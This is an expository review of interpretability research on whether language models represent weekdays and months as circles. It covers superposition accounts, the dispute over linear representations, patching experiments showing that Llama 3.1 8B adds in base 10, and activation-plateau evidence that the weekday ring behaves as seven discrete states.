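Any matrix with this shifted-row form has waves as its eigenvectors, whatever its entries are. The circle comes first only because the links weaken with distance. If the 1s and 0s in the example were swapped, so that January was linked to July but not to April, the two-cycle wave would have an eigenvalue of 5 and the one-cycle waves an eigenvalue of 3. The leading PCA direction would then put January and July at the same point.

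Karkada and colleagues find that in real text the links fall off roughly exponentially with distance. For many evenly spaced words around a cycle, the wave with n cycles then has a height proportional to

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ measures how slowly the links fade, in units of half the cycle. With σ = 1, the two-cycle wave is about half as high as the one-cycle wave, so the ripples are considerable. Historical years don't wrap around, and for them the theory gives an open curve whose waves don't complete a whole number of cycles.

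The theory also explains how a curved concept, such as release year, can be easy to read with a linear probe. The probe can add the waves together to approximate a straight ramp. For a one-dimensional concept, the best probe's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of PCA directions it uses.

The predicted curves match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model. PCA produces waves from almost any similarities that fall steadily with distance, so this agreement is not very surprising. Karkada and colleagues add an explanation of why the similarities have that form.

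Karkada and colleagues ran a stronger test by removing the supposed cause. They took the matrix for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and deleted every entry that linked one month to another. The resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings still had the months in a ring in the right order (the plot leaves out May, which has other meanings). The ring can therefore come from the rest of the vocabulary without direct links between months, because "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the ring, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. In their model of this effect, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144, so the deletion has a negligible effect in a large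 vocabulary.

The proofs cover only word embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. In a language model, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the ring of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet explain this.

### Circles made of one-direction features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, study what happens when a network must store many features in few dimensions. They use the setup from *Toy Models of Superposition*. A list f of d features goes into m dimensions and comes out again:

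f̂ = ReLU( WᵀWf + b )

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and training makes f̂ as close to f as possible. Each column wᵢ of W is the direction for one feature, so every feature has one direction by construction. The reconstruction of a single feature is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢᵀwⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ ), summing over all j other than i

The sum is interference from other features. *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly treats it as noise, which the network limits by spreading the directions apart and using the ReLU to cut off what remains. Prieto and colleagues point out that interference can help when features occur together. A text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so December's contribution to the reconstruction of Christmas is often correct.

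In their simplest experiment, twelve on/off features had cyclic correlations like those of the months. The result depended on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions m | Arrangement of the 12 directions |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | A circle, as in PCA |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | All perpendicular, with no circle |

The next experiment used real text. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the network had to compress this list. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a ring. PCA on the raw word lists, without a network, gave the same ring. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. In 81% of the held-out samples containing "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction.

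Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours these shared arrangements. Storing d features separately and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto their m main directions of variation requires only m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the first total is about ten times the second.

A ring can also appear before the network stores the individual features well. In these experiments, words that the network reconstructed poorly were still placed among related words. This would fit the finding that GPT-2 arranges the months in a ring but can hardly answer questions about them, though Prieto and colleagues didn't test GPT-2.

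The two statistical accounts differ about what happens to a ring when there are plenty of dimensions. In the account by Karkada and colleagues, extra dimensions add ripples but leave the ring in place, because the vectors reproduce the links between words. Prieto and colleagues train a network to recover each word separately, so extra dimensions eventually remove the ring. The ring of months disappeared at fewer dimensions than the ordered arrangement of Roman numerals, probably because months are more frequent and so get more of the space. Researchers generally assume that a language model has far more features than dimensions, which would put it in the range where rings survive, but neither account covers a network trained to predict the next token.

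Correlations in the data can't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no pair was more common than another. The network still placed the numbers on circles, because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. Keeping only the directions for these sines and cosines left an accuracy of 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because a direction holds a number such as a cosine. Presence-coding features indicate whether something is there, such as the word "December". A circle of months in a language model could have either origin, or both.

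### Whether circles are counterexamples

Lee and colleagues cite the circles for days and months and the helix for numbers as evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent every feature linearly. On this reading, "day of the week" is one feature, and no single direction can represent its circle of values.

Prieto and colleagues reply that the features may be the individual months. In their networks, "January" and "February" each have one direction, and these directions form a ring only because the words occur together and the networks have a limited number of dimensions. Such a ring is consistent with each feature having one direction and with features adding together.

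Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a similar position for representations in general in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K vectors from one large dictionary, with non-negative strengths. If the inputs are varied enough, this dictionary is essentially unique. To reproduce the activations exactly, no other dictionary can use fewer vectors per input, and a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K vectors for some inputs. The dictionary vectors, which they call atoms, would then be real units of the model. Larger sparse autoencoders should also recover the atoms that smaller ones found. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the vectors in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072.

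To account for rings, Peng and colleagues gave one of the models the 366 dates of a leap year and picked out twelve dictionary vectors related to months. PCA on the vectors' activation strengths alone, ignoring their directions, recovered the curve of dates. The ring would therefore appear even if the vectors were all perpendicular, because neighbouring dates activate similar sets of vectors. This makes rings consistent with the theory but doesn't favour it, since PCA would produce a ring from any overlapping detectors arranged around a cycle. Peng and colleagues also chose the twelve vectors by exploring the data, and they have yet to test the theory on the residual stream.

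Bhalla and colleagues found similar vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, each responding to part of a curve, and interpreted them as fragments of a manifold. The disagreement is over whether the curve or the vectors are more fundamental. Larger dictionaries should keep the vectors on a curve if the vectors are fundamental, and replace them with finer pieces if they are arbitrary pieces of a continuous curve. The 70% figure covers vectors for all kinds of concepts, so it doesn't establish which happens to vectors on curves.

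Yao and colleagues accept that the days and months form circles that no single direction can represent, but deny that this is a failure of linearity. They treat a two-dimensional linear feature as a plane. An invertible linear change of coordinates turns lines into lines and planes into planes, so both count equally as linear objects. It also turns circles into ellipses, so by this standard the plane and the order of the days matter more than the circle's exact shape. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about fixed offsets, linear readouts, sums of features and subspaces, so evidence against one need not count against the others.

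The claim about fixed offsets clearly fails for a circle. Suppose that one vector v takes the activation for each day to that of the next. After seven steps, the activation has moved by 7v and must be back where it started, so v is zero and all seven days coincide. The other versions fare better:

| Version of the hypothesis | Does a weekday circle contradict it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed offset leads from each value to the next | Yes |
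| Each feature the model uses has one direction, and "day of the week" is a feature | Yes, if the model uses the circle |
| Each feature the model uses has one direction, and every day is its own feature | No |
| An activation is a sum of features, which may have several dimensions | No |
| A linear formula can read the concept | Partly: it can single out any one day, but it can't give the day's number from 1 to 7 using the circle alone |
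| Scaling a feature changes only its strength | Only if the radius carries no information about strength |

The last row is relevant to Olah's suggestion that being able to add and scale features matters more than each feature having one dimension. Prieto and colleagues think value-coding features may conflict with this. Doubling a feature that encodes a cosine gives a different cosine, possibly one greater than 1, instead of a stronger version of the same value. But the rings in GPT-2 were closer to cones. On a cone, the distance from the tip can represent how strongly the concept is present, and the angle can represent which day it is. Modell and colleagues define a feature this way, as a strength multiplied by a vector of length 1. Scaling then works as Olah requires, and only the change from one day to another is a rotation.

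Lee and colleagues also describe a causal version, which concerns pairs of opposites such as "king" and "queen". Its proofs apply only to a model's last layer, so a ring formed by the seven days of the week in a middle layer neither supports nor contradicts them.

Most of the dispute is therefore about what to call a feature, and more plots of rings won't resolve it. But the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis concerns the features that networks use. If a ring is only a by-product of words occurring together, and later layers treat each day separately, the strong version survives. If later layers compute with the position on the ring, "day of the week" is a feature in its own right, and it needs two directions. Deciding between these requires changing the position on the ring and observing what the model does.

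## Intervention tests of whether models compute with the weekday circle

Researchers can test whether a model uses its weekday circle by changing an activation's position on the circle and checking whether the answer changes to match. It does in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But a later study found that Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, answers questions about days and months by converting the days and months to ordinary numbers and adding those. A circle can therefore affect the answer even if the model does its arithmetic elsewhere.

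### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Kantamneni and Tegmark used it to test the number helix. If a model is reading "Two days from Monday is", a researcher can replace one of its activations with the matching one from a source prompt, "Two days from Friday is". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the model uses information about the starting day from that activation.

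Replacing the whole activation shows where the information is but not what form it takes. To test a particular subspace, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation inside it:

h → h + UUᵀ(h_source − h)

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing any such result with the effect of patching the whole activation. That patch requires no fitting or training, so its effect comes from the network rather than the method.

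### Moving the starting day around the circle

Engels and colleagues used the 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions on which GPT-2 had done no better than guessing. The questions cover every starting day or month and every interval up to one full cycle. A weekday answer counted as correct if the right day scored highest among the seven. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday and 143 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Both models failed when the same arithmetic was written in symbols, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)". In 13 of its 18 weekday errors, Mistral's answer was one day too early. It also missed all seven questions about an interval of seven days, where the answer is the starting day.

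The intervention needs a formula that locates the circle. Engels and colleagues took the activation at the token for the starting day, numbered the days from 0 to 6, and gave day j the target

circle(j) = ( cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7) )

They ran PCA on the activations and kept five directions, the rows of a matrix W. They fitted a 2 × 5 matrix P by least squares, so that PWh came as close as possible to circle(j). They call this a circular probe. The PCA step limits overfitting, because a linear formula with thousands of coefficients could place 49 prompts anywhere. But even five coefficients per coordinate can fit seven days fairly easily, so a good fit is weak evidence for a circle, and the intervention matters more.

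To move the starting day to Friday, they replaced the activation as follows:

h → m + WᵀP⁺( circle(Friday) − PWm )

Here m is the average activation over the prompts, and P⁺ turns the two circle coordinates back into five PCA coordinates. The new position comes from the formula for the circle, not from a recorded activation. Engels and colleagues set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value because other parts of the activation might also encode the original day, and later layers could use them to undo the edit.

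They tried each of the six other days as the new start for every weekday question, which made 294 interventions, and each of the eleven other months for every month question, which made 1,584. They scored each intervention by the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer that fits the new start. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the weekday average was −2.58, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the original (e^2.58 ≈ 13).

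In the early layers of both models, placing the activation on the circle had almost the same effect as patching the whole activation. Two coordinates therefore seem to carry nearly everything about the starting day that later layers use. The circle intervention also usually worked better than patching all five PCA directions, but the comparison was uneven because the PCA patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day, while the circle intervention averaged them out. Both kinds of edit stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token.

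Engels and colleagues fitted the probe on the same kind of question they used to test it, so as a check they repeated the intervention in the weekday plane they had found with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. The average at layer 8 was −2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1. This plane also worked two layers earlier, where the average was −2.32 and the probe from layer 8 had no effect (0.029). The result therefore doesn't depend on finding the circle with this probe.

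They also placed activations off the circle, anywhere from its centre to twice its radius, at layer 5 of Mistral. They concluded from the answers that the angle encodes the starting day. But seven separate day detectors could produce the same wedge-shaped pattern of answers without measuring an angle. If later layers compute one weighted sum for each day, which is largest in that day's direction, the highest sum will belong to the day nearest in angle, whatever the distance from the centre.

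Finally, Engels and colleagues looked for the answer at the last token, where PCA alone showed no circle. They subtracted everything that a regression could predict from the starting day and the interval separately. What remained at layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that the models might use trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do. In the "clock" method, a network adds two angles with identities such as

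cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

If a model used rotation on the weekday circle, it would compute "three days after Friday" by rotating three sevenths of a turn, and it would need no extra step to pass the end of the week. But finding a circle doesn't show which method a network uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark recount that researchers found a rival method, called "pizza", in some of the small networks.

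### Base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B

If a model computes by rotating along the circle, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B is less accurate when the answer wraps around to a new cycle. The model answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of those that ran past December. For weekdays, with Monday as the first day, the figures were 95% and 65%. The questions covered up to two full cycles, so those that wrapped around also had longer intervals. But even within one cycle, most errors came from questions that wrapped around.

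They propose that the model handles "six months after August" in three steps. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition does use circles, but they are the base-10 circles for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and not a circle of twelve months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company's own summary of the work, gives the sums:

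| Period | Six | August (8) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4, after wrapping around |

These three positions determine only the last digit of the sum, so they are the same for 4, 14 and 24. The model also has circles with longer periods, such as 20, 50 and 100, and positions on those circles can distinguish these numbers. The proposal is testable because 2 and 14 are the same point on a twelve-month circle but different points on the circles of period 5 and 10.

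To find where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to patch. They trained one subspace so that patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" would produce December, two months after October. They then tested the learned subspaces on new pairs. For weekdays, patching just before the MLP in layer 18 produced the predicted answer in 98.7% of cases for the starting day and 98.5% for the interval. Patching the answer just after that MLP worked in 98.3% of cases. For months, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points from just before to just after the same MLP. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

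In a more informative experiment, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks. When they patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they were about as accurate as the model is without intervention. When they patched month questions into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. Two questions whose answer was March produced different numbers if their sums were 3 and 15, which a twelve-month circle cannot explain.

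This also explains many of the wrap-around errors. On month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose outputs overlapped most with the subspace for the sum in ordinary addition. They zeroed either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. The table shows accuracy for intervals within one cycle and for addition with numbers up to 100.

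| Task | No intervention | Only the 28 neurons left | 28 neurons removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The researchers chose the neurons for their role in addition, so the large effect of removing them on weekday and month problems is good evidence that these tasks share machinery with addition. But accuracy stayed well above chance without these neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute. Individual neurons also behave as the proposal predicts. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

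### Weak points in the evidence for addition

Feucht and colleagues set the base-10 circles directly to a new sum. On average this changed the answer as predicted, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Even then, the intervention largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire acknowledges that the account is incomplete for this reason. Enlarging the circles this much probably pushes the activations off-distribution, so the result is weak evidence about how the model works on ordinary inputs.

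DAS has a related problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching a subspace can mislead. One direction may vary with the concept but not affect the output, while another could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the diagonal between them changes the activation along the second direction, and so changes the answer through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. The training objective can also inflate the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS trained with cross-entropy, the loss that Feucht and colleagues used, had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in most places inside the networks they tested. In one small model, patching a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input.

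The high DAS percentages are therefore not enough to show that the model uses these subspaces. But patching whole activations, which involves no training, also pointed to the last token, where the interval arrives at layer 15 and the answer appears around layer 18. Feucht and colleagues also trained the subspaces for each task separately, so they never trained a subspace to make a month question produce 14 in an addition problem. This criticism applies less to Engels and colleagues' circular probe, because they fitted it to the activations and not to the effect of the intervention.

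The evidence for addition is also weaker for weekdays than for months, because weekdays have no standard numbering. The patching results made sense only if Monday was numbered 5, while steering worked best if Saturday was numbered 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose these numberings after seeing the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The neuron experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the numbering.

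### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues changed the token for the starting day, mostly in the first half of the model, while Feucht and colleagues mainly studied the last token at layer 18. Their results fit together as a sequence:

| Stage | Place | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting day | Its own token | Weekday circle |
| Sum | Last token, layer 18 | Base-10 number circles |
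| Answer | Last token, from about layers 22 to 25 | Weekday circle |

Feucht and colleagues also found the weekday circle at the starting day's token. At the last token, their probes couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, which fits the circle Engels and colleagues found at layer 25. The failure to find one at layer 18 is weak evidence by itself that the sum happens in other coordinates, because the probes searched only the top five PCA directions. Engels and colleagues had already found that the starting day and the interval can hide the circle of answers from PCA. The patching between tasks is better evidence that the sum happens elsewhere.

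The results conflict with the suggestion that models add days by trigonometry on the weekday circle, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model that Feucht and colleagues studied. They don't claim that the mechanism is general. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports base-10 circles for numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the two models that Engels and colleagues tested. Editing those circles often changed the number as intended. These models therefore have the coordinates that the mechanism would need, but it is unknown whether they use them to add days.

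If models convert the day to a number before adding, the conversion can work from the circle alone. When Engels and colleagues intervened, only the two circle coordinates of the activation carried the new day, and the answer still changed. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites the addition result as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it. That describes the addition fairly, but the circle may still supply the addition's input. Researchers could test this by moving the starting day around the circle and checking whether the number at layer 18 changes accordingly.

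### What changing the circle proves

When Engels and colleagues set the circle's coordinates to Friday's values, the model tended to answer as if the prompt had said Friday. This shows that the circle plays a role in the task and isn't only a by-product of word statistics. It doesn't show that the model gets from one day to another by moving along the circle, because a model that recognised seven separate points and looked up the answer in a table of 49 entries would respond to these edits in the same way. Engels and colleagues' claim that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks" therefore goes further than the interventions support.

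Linear steering can change the day without following the circle. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used it on the month and weekday tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To change January to February, they added the difference between the two months' centroids to the activation at the starting month's token. This shifted the models towards the new answer, mainly when applied in the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, steering worked mainly when applied at the last token, using centroids for the predicted answers. Linear steering can work on a curved representation if it starts at one value and stops at another, because the difference vector carries the average January activation exactly to the average February one.

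## Whether the gaps between the weekdays mean anything to the model

Researchers observe seven groups of activations, one for each day, and draw the ring that connects them. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent, for example, Monday night or uncertainty about which day it is. If it represents nothing, even an edit that follows the ring exactly would move activations to places the model doesn't use. Gupta and colleagues tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the structure is better described as seven separate states than as a continuous ring.

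### Early and late on the same day

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle of weekdays represents time as continuous. They saw that the plain day names cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours, so they looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took the activations at layer 30, and projected them onto the plane of the plain day names. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

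This was a plot, with no intervention and no comparison with words unrelated to time. The ring is continuous only if ordinary inputs produce activations in the gaps between the weekdays, and activations there affect the model's behaviour as in-between values should.

### Activation plateaus

One of Gupta and colleagues' tests relies on activation plateaus, regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on what the model computes from it. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions, keeping their length the same. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Random points in the same space had no such plateau around them.

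Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using 1,000 perturbations for each kind of starting point. Plateaus were weaker around random points than around real activations, even though the random points had the same mean and the same spread in every direction. They were also weaker around activations built from the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder. Low sensitivity to perturbation therefore tends to mark activations that ordinary inputs produce, which is why Gupta and colleagues use it as a sign that an activation is natural.

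Plateaus also appear on the way from one real activation to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts with activations A and B after the first layer, and put the model at points between them:

h = A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1

The model's final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". It changed at a steady rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues interpret this as two regions in the first case and one shared region in the second. The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. The researchers saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

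The jump also depends on how many layers come after the edit. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) found that each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant, while holding attention constant made little difference.

A made-up formula shows how this can happen. Suppose each layer changes x, the fraction of the way from A to B, to 3x² − 2x³. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 in place and pulls every other point between 0 and 1 towards the nearer end. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three. Together, many layers that each bend the response slightly turn it into a step.

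### The sensitivity map

Gupta and colleagues used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. They averaged the layer-2 activations at the day's token to get seven centroids, and fitted a smooth closed curve σ(u) through them, where u is the position along the curve. To move a prompt about day s to position u, they replaced its activation as follows:

h → h + σ(u) − c_s

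Here c_s is the centroid for day s. The edit keeps whatever else the sentence contributed to the activation. When u is the position of another day, the edit is ordinary linear steering with a difference in means.

They then read the residual stream at the full stop in layer 28. Equal steps along the curve changed this activation much more when the edited point was between two days than when it was near one, and this contrast grew from layer to layer.

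They also measured sensitivity to small changes in every direction, using the Jacobian. This is a matrix J in which Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which coordinate i of the late activation changes with coordinate j of the early one, so a small edit δ changes the late activation by about Jδ. Its overall size,

‖J‖ = √( Σ Jᵢⱼ² )

is proportional to the typical (root-mean-square) effect of a small edit in a random direction. Gupta and colleagues calculated this at positions from the centre of the ring out to 1.6 times its radius. The resulting map had seven minima, one at each day, which extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

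The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the small change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the span of the centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
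| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large values are for movement along the ring, and they show that later layers treat a whole stretch of positions around Monday as Monday, then switch to Tuesday over a short distance. This is good evidence that the model doesn't read position on the ring as a continuous quantity. But any model that reliably distinguishes Monday from Tuesday despite noise has to switch somewhere between them, so the switch doesn't establish that activations in the gap are unnatural. The earlier evidence linking plateaus to natural activations came largely from random directions, and in those directions the difference is 9% in Llama and zero in GPT-2 XL.

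The names of the days account for part of the pattern. Moving an activation towards Tuesday changes the score of the token "Tuesday" even in sentences where no weekday is likely to come next. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday tokens from the output, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens also showed a weaker pattern with seven peaks. The tokens with the most regular pattern were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens.

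It is also unclear what causes plateaus. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) lists several explanations. Models that store more features than they have dimensions may need to suppress interference between those features. Training may make models robust to small changes. Or the layers may return activations to a manifold after a small push off it. This last explanation would fit best with treating low sensitivity as a sign of a natural activation.

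Their own experiments favour error correction, though not decisively. They rotated activations towards directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and towards mixtures of two such directions. Across six models, including Gemma 2 9B, they usually had to rotate activations further towards a mixture than towards a single concept before the output changed. Their fitted formula implies that the difference was typically about 5% for an even mixture. Mixtures of random directions showed almost no such difference. The model's sensitivity therefore depends on the direction of the rotation as well as on where the activation lies.

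The choice of comparison can also change the result. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used a more suitable set of comparison directions and found that sparse autoencoder errors no longer had unusually large effects. Heimersheim then became less confident in his earlier finding that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to pushes towards other real activations. The plateaus don't depend on that finding. Heimersheim co-authored all these plateau studies and the weekday study, so support from an independent group would make the evidence much stronger.

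### Why late steering looks smooth

Goodfire's *Manifold steering* describes a smooth transition instead, in which moving along a fitted curve shifts probability from one weekday to its neighbour. Gupta and colleagues found that the difference depends on where one edits the model. On the same kind of question, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", editing the weekday's token at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while editing the last token at layer 28 changed it smoothly.

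Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an edit at layer 28 leaves few layers that could move the activation towards one of the days. The model's last operation is also linear, apart from rescaling. If an activation is halfway between the averages for Monday and Tuesday, each day's score is therefore roughly halfway between its scores at those two averages, and the days share the probability. The output would change smoothly between Monday and Tuesday even if no ordinary input ever produced an activation between their averages.

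The two edits differ in more than depth, since one changes the starting day and the other changes the answer. But Shinkle and Heimersheim varied only the layer, always editing the last token, and found the same progression from steps to gradual change. Gupta and colleagues avoided questions in their main experiment because questions might force the model to choose a day. Weekday names had 74% of the next-token probability in the questions and 2% in the ordinary sentences, yet both showed steps after edits at layer 2.

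### Time of day

Gupta and colleagues tested the time-of-day claim with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times and all seven days. The clock time was easy to find in the activations at the weekday's token, but it lay almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. That plane contained only 0.2% of the variance among the average activations for each hour. The first PCA direction tracked the hour, and the second and third contained the ring.

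The remaining part shifted as Engels and colleagues had described. Early times moved a day slightly towards the previous day, and late times moved it towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If each day's centroid represented noon and the angle tracked the clock, midnight would be about 26 degrees away. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts about as large as those from times of day.

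Gupta and colleagues then used an intervention to test whether the model uses the angle to represent time. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", where the next words show which hour the model predicts. They added up the probabilities of 625 ways to write a clock time and took the average hour, treating the 24 hours as a circle. They tested 12 sentence beginnings with all seven days, after excluding beginnings for which the model already strongly favoured one hour.

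Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. An edit of the same length in the direction that separates late from early times, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. A random edit of that length changed the prediction by less than 0.03 hours.

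The model therefore has a usable representation of time at the weekday's token, but it is not the angle on the ring. Since the off-ring edit worked, the negative result for the ring can't be due to choosing the wrong token or making the edit too short. The main remaining limitation is that Engels and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B, whereas these measurements come from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Uncertainty between two days

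The gaps could instead represent doubt about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The sentences covered every pair of days at five levels of preference, from always one day to always the other. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop of each sentence.

As the sentence's preference for one day weakened, activations moved towards the centre of the ring. If points on the arc between two days represented doubt, activations should have moved around the ring instead. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence indicated only one day. For days two apart, this distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii. The angle from the nearest day's spoke hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along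 that day's spoke and moved outwards as the preference became stronger.

This result depends on keeping the two groups of activations separate. On a regular ring, the point midway between Monday and Wednesday lies in the same direction from the center as Tuesday, at 0.62 of the radius. If half the activations were at Monday and half at Wednesday, their average would look like a weak representation of Tuesday, even though none of them represented Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues therefore plotted the individual activations and averaged each group separately. The same pattern appeared with five other kinds of wording, including stated odds and percentages.

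The inward movement fits the cone that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2, whose radius tracked intensity. The model would then represent a sentence that could mean Monday or Thursday as a weak Monday or a weak Thursday, not as a day in between. But the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, the pairs for which a position on the arc would make most sense. The researchers also didn't intervene on the distance from the centre, so it isn't known whether the model uses it to represent confidence.

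### Weekdays in natural text

Artificial sentences might miss whatever normally fills the gaps between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and analysed the other 32,799.

In that plane, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Many activations for Monday therefore lay in the gaps or nearer to another day's average.

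There are two ways this could happen. The preceding text might rotate days around the ring, so that some Mondays are closer to Tuesday in meaning, or it might shift the whole ring sideways. To separate these, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days, which gave seven activations with identical preceding text. One can write the activation for text c and day s as

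h(c, s) = t(c) + r(s) + e(c, s)

where t(c) is a shift that the text gives to every day, r(s) is the day's usual position, and e(c, s) is whatever remains. Subtracting the average of the seven activations removes t(c) completely. A rotation would survive the subtraction because it moves each day in a different direction.

The subtraction reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, removing about seven eighths of the variance. The activations formed seven distinct clusters without any rotation to align the sets. The preceding text therefore mostly translates the ring, with some change in its size, and barely rotates it. This is the strongest of the four results because it covers ordinary text and doesn't depend on any theory of plateaus, though some rarer kind of text may fill the arcs.

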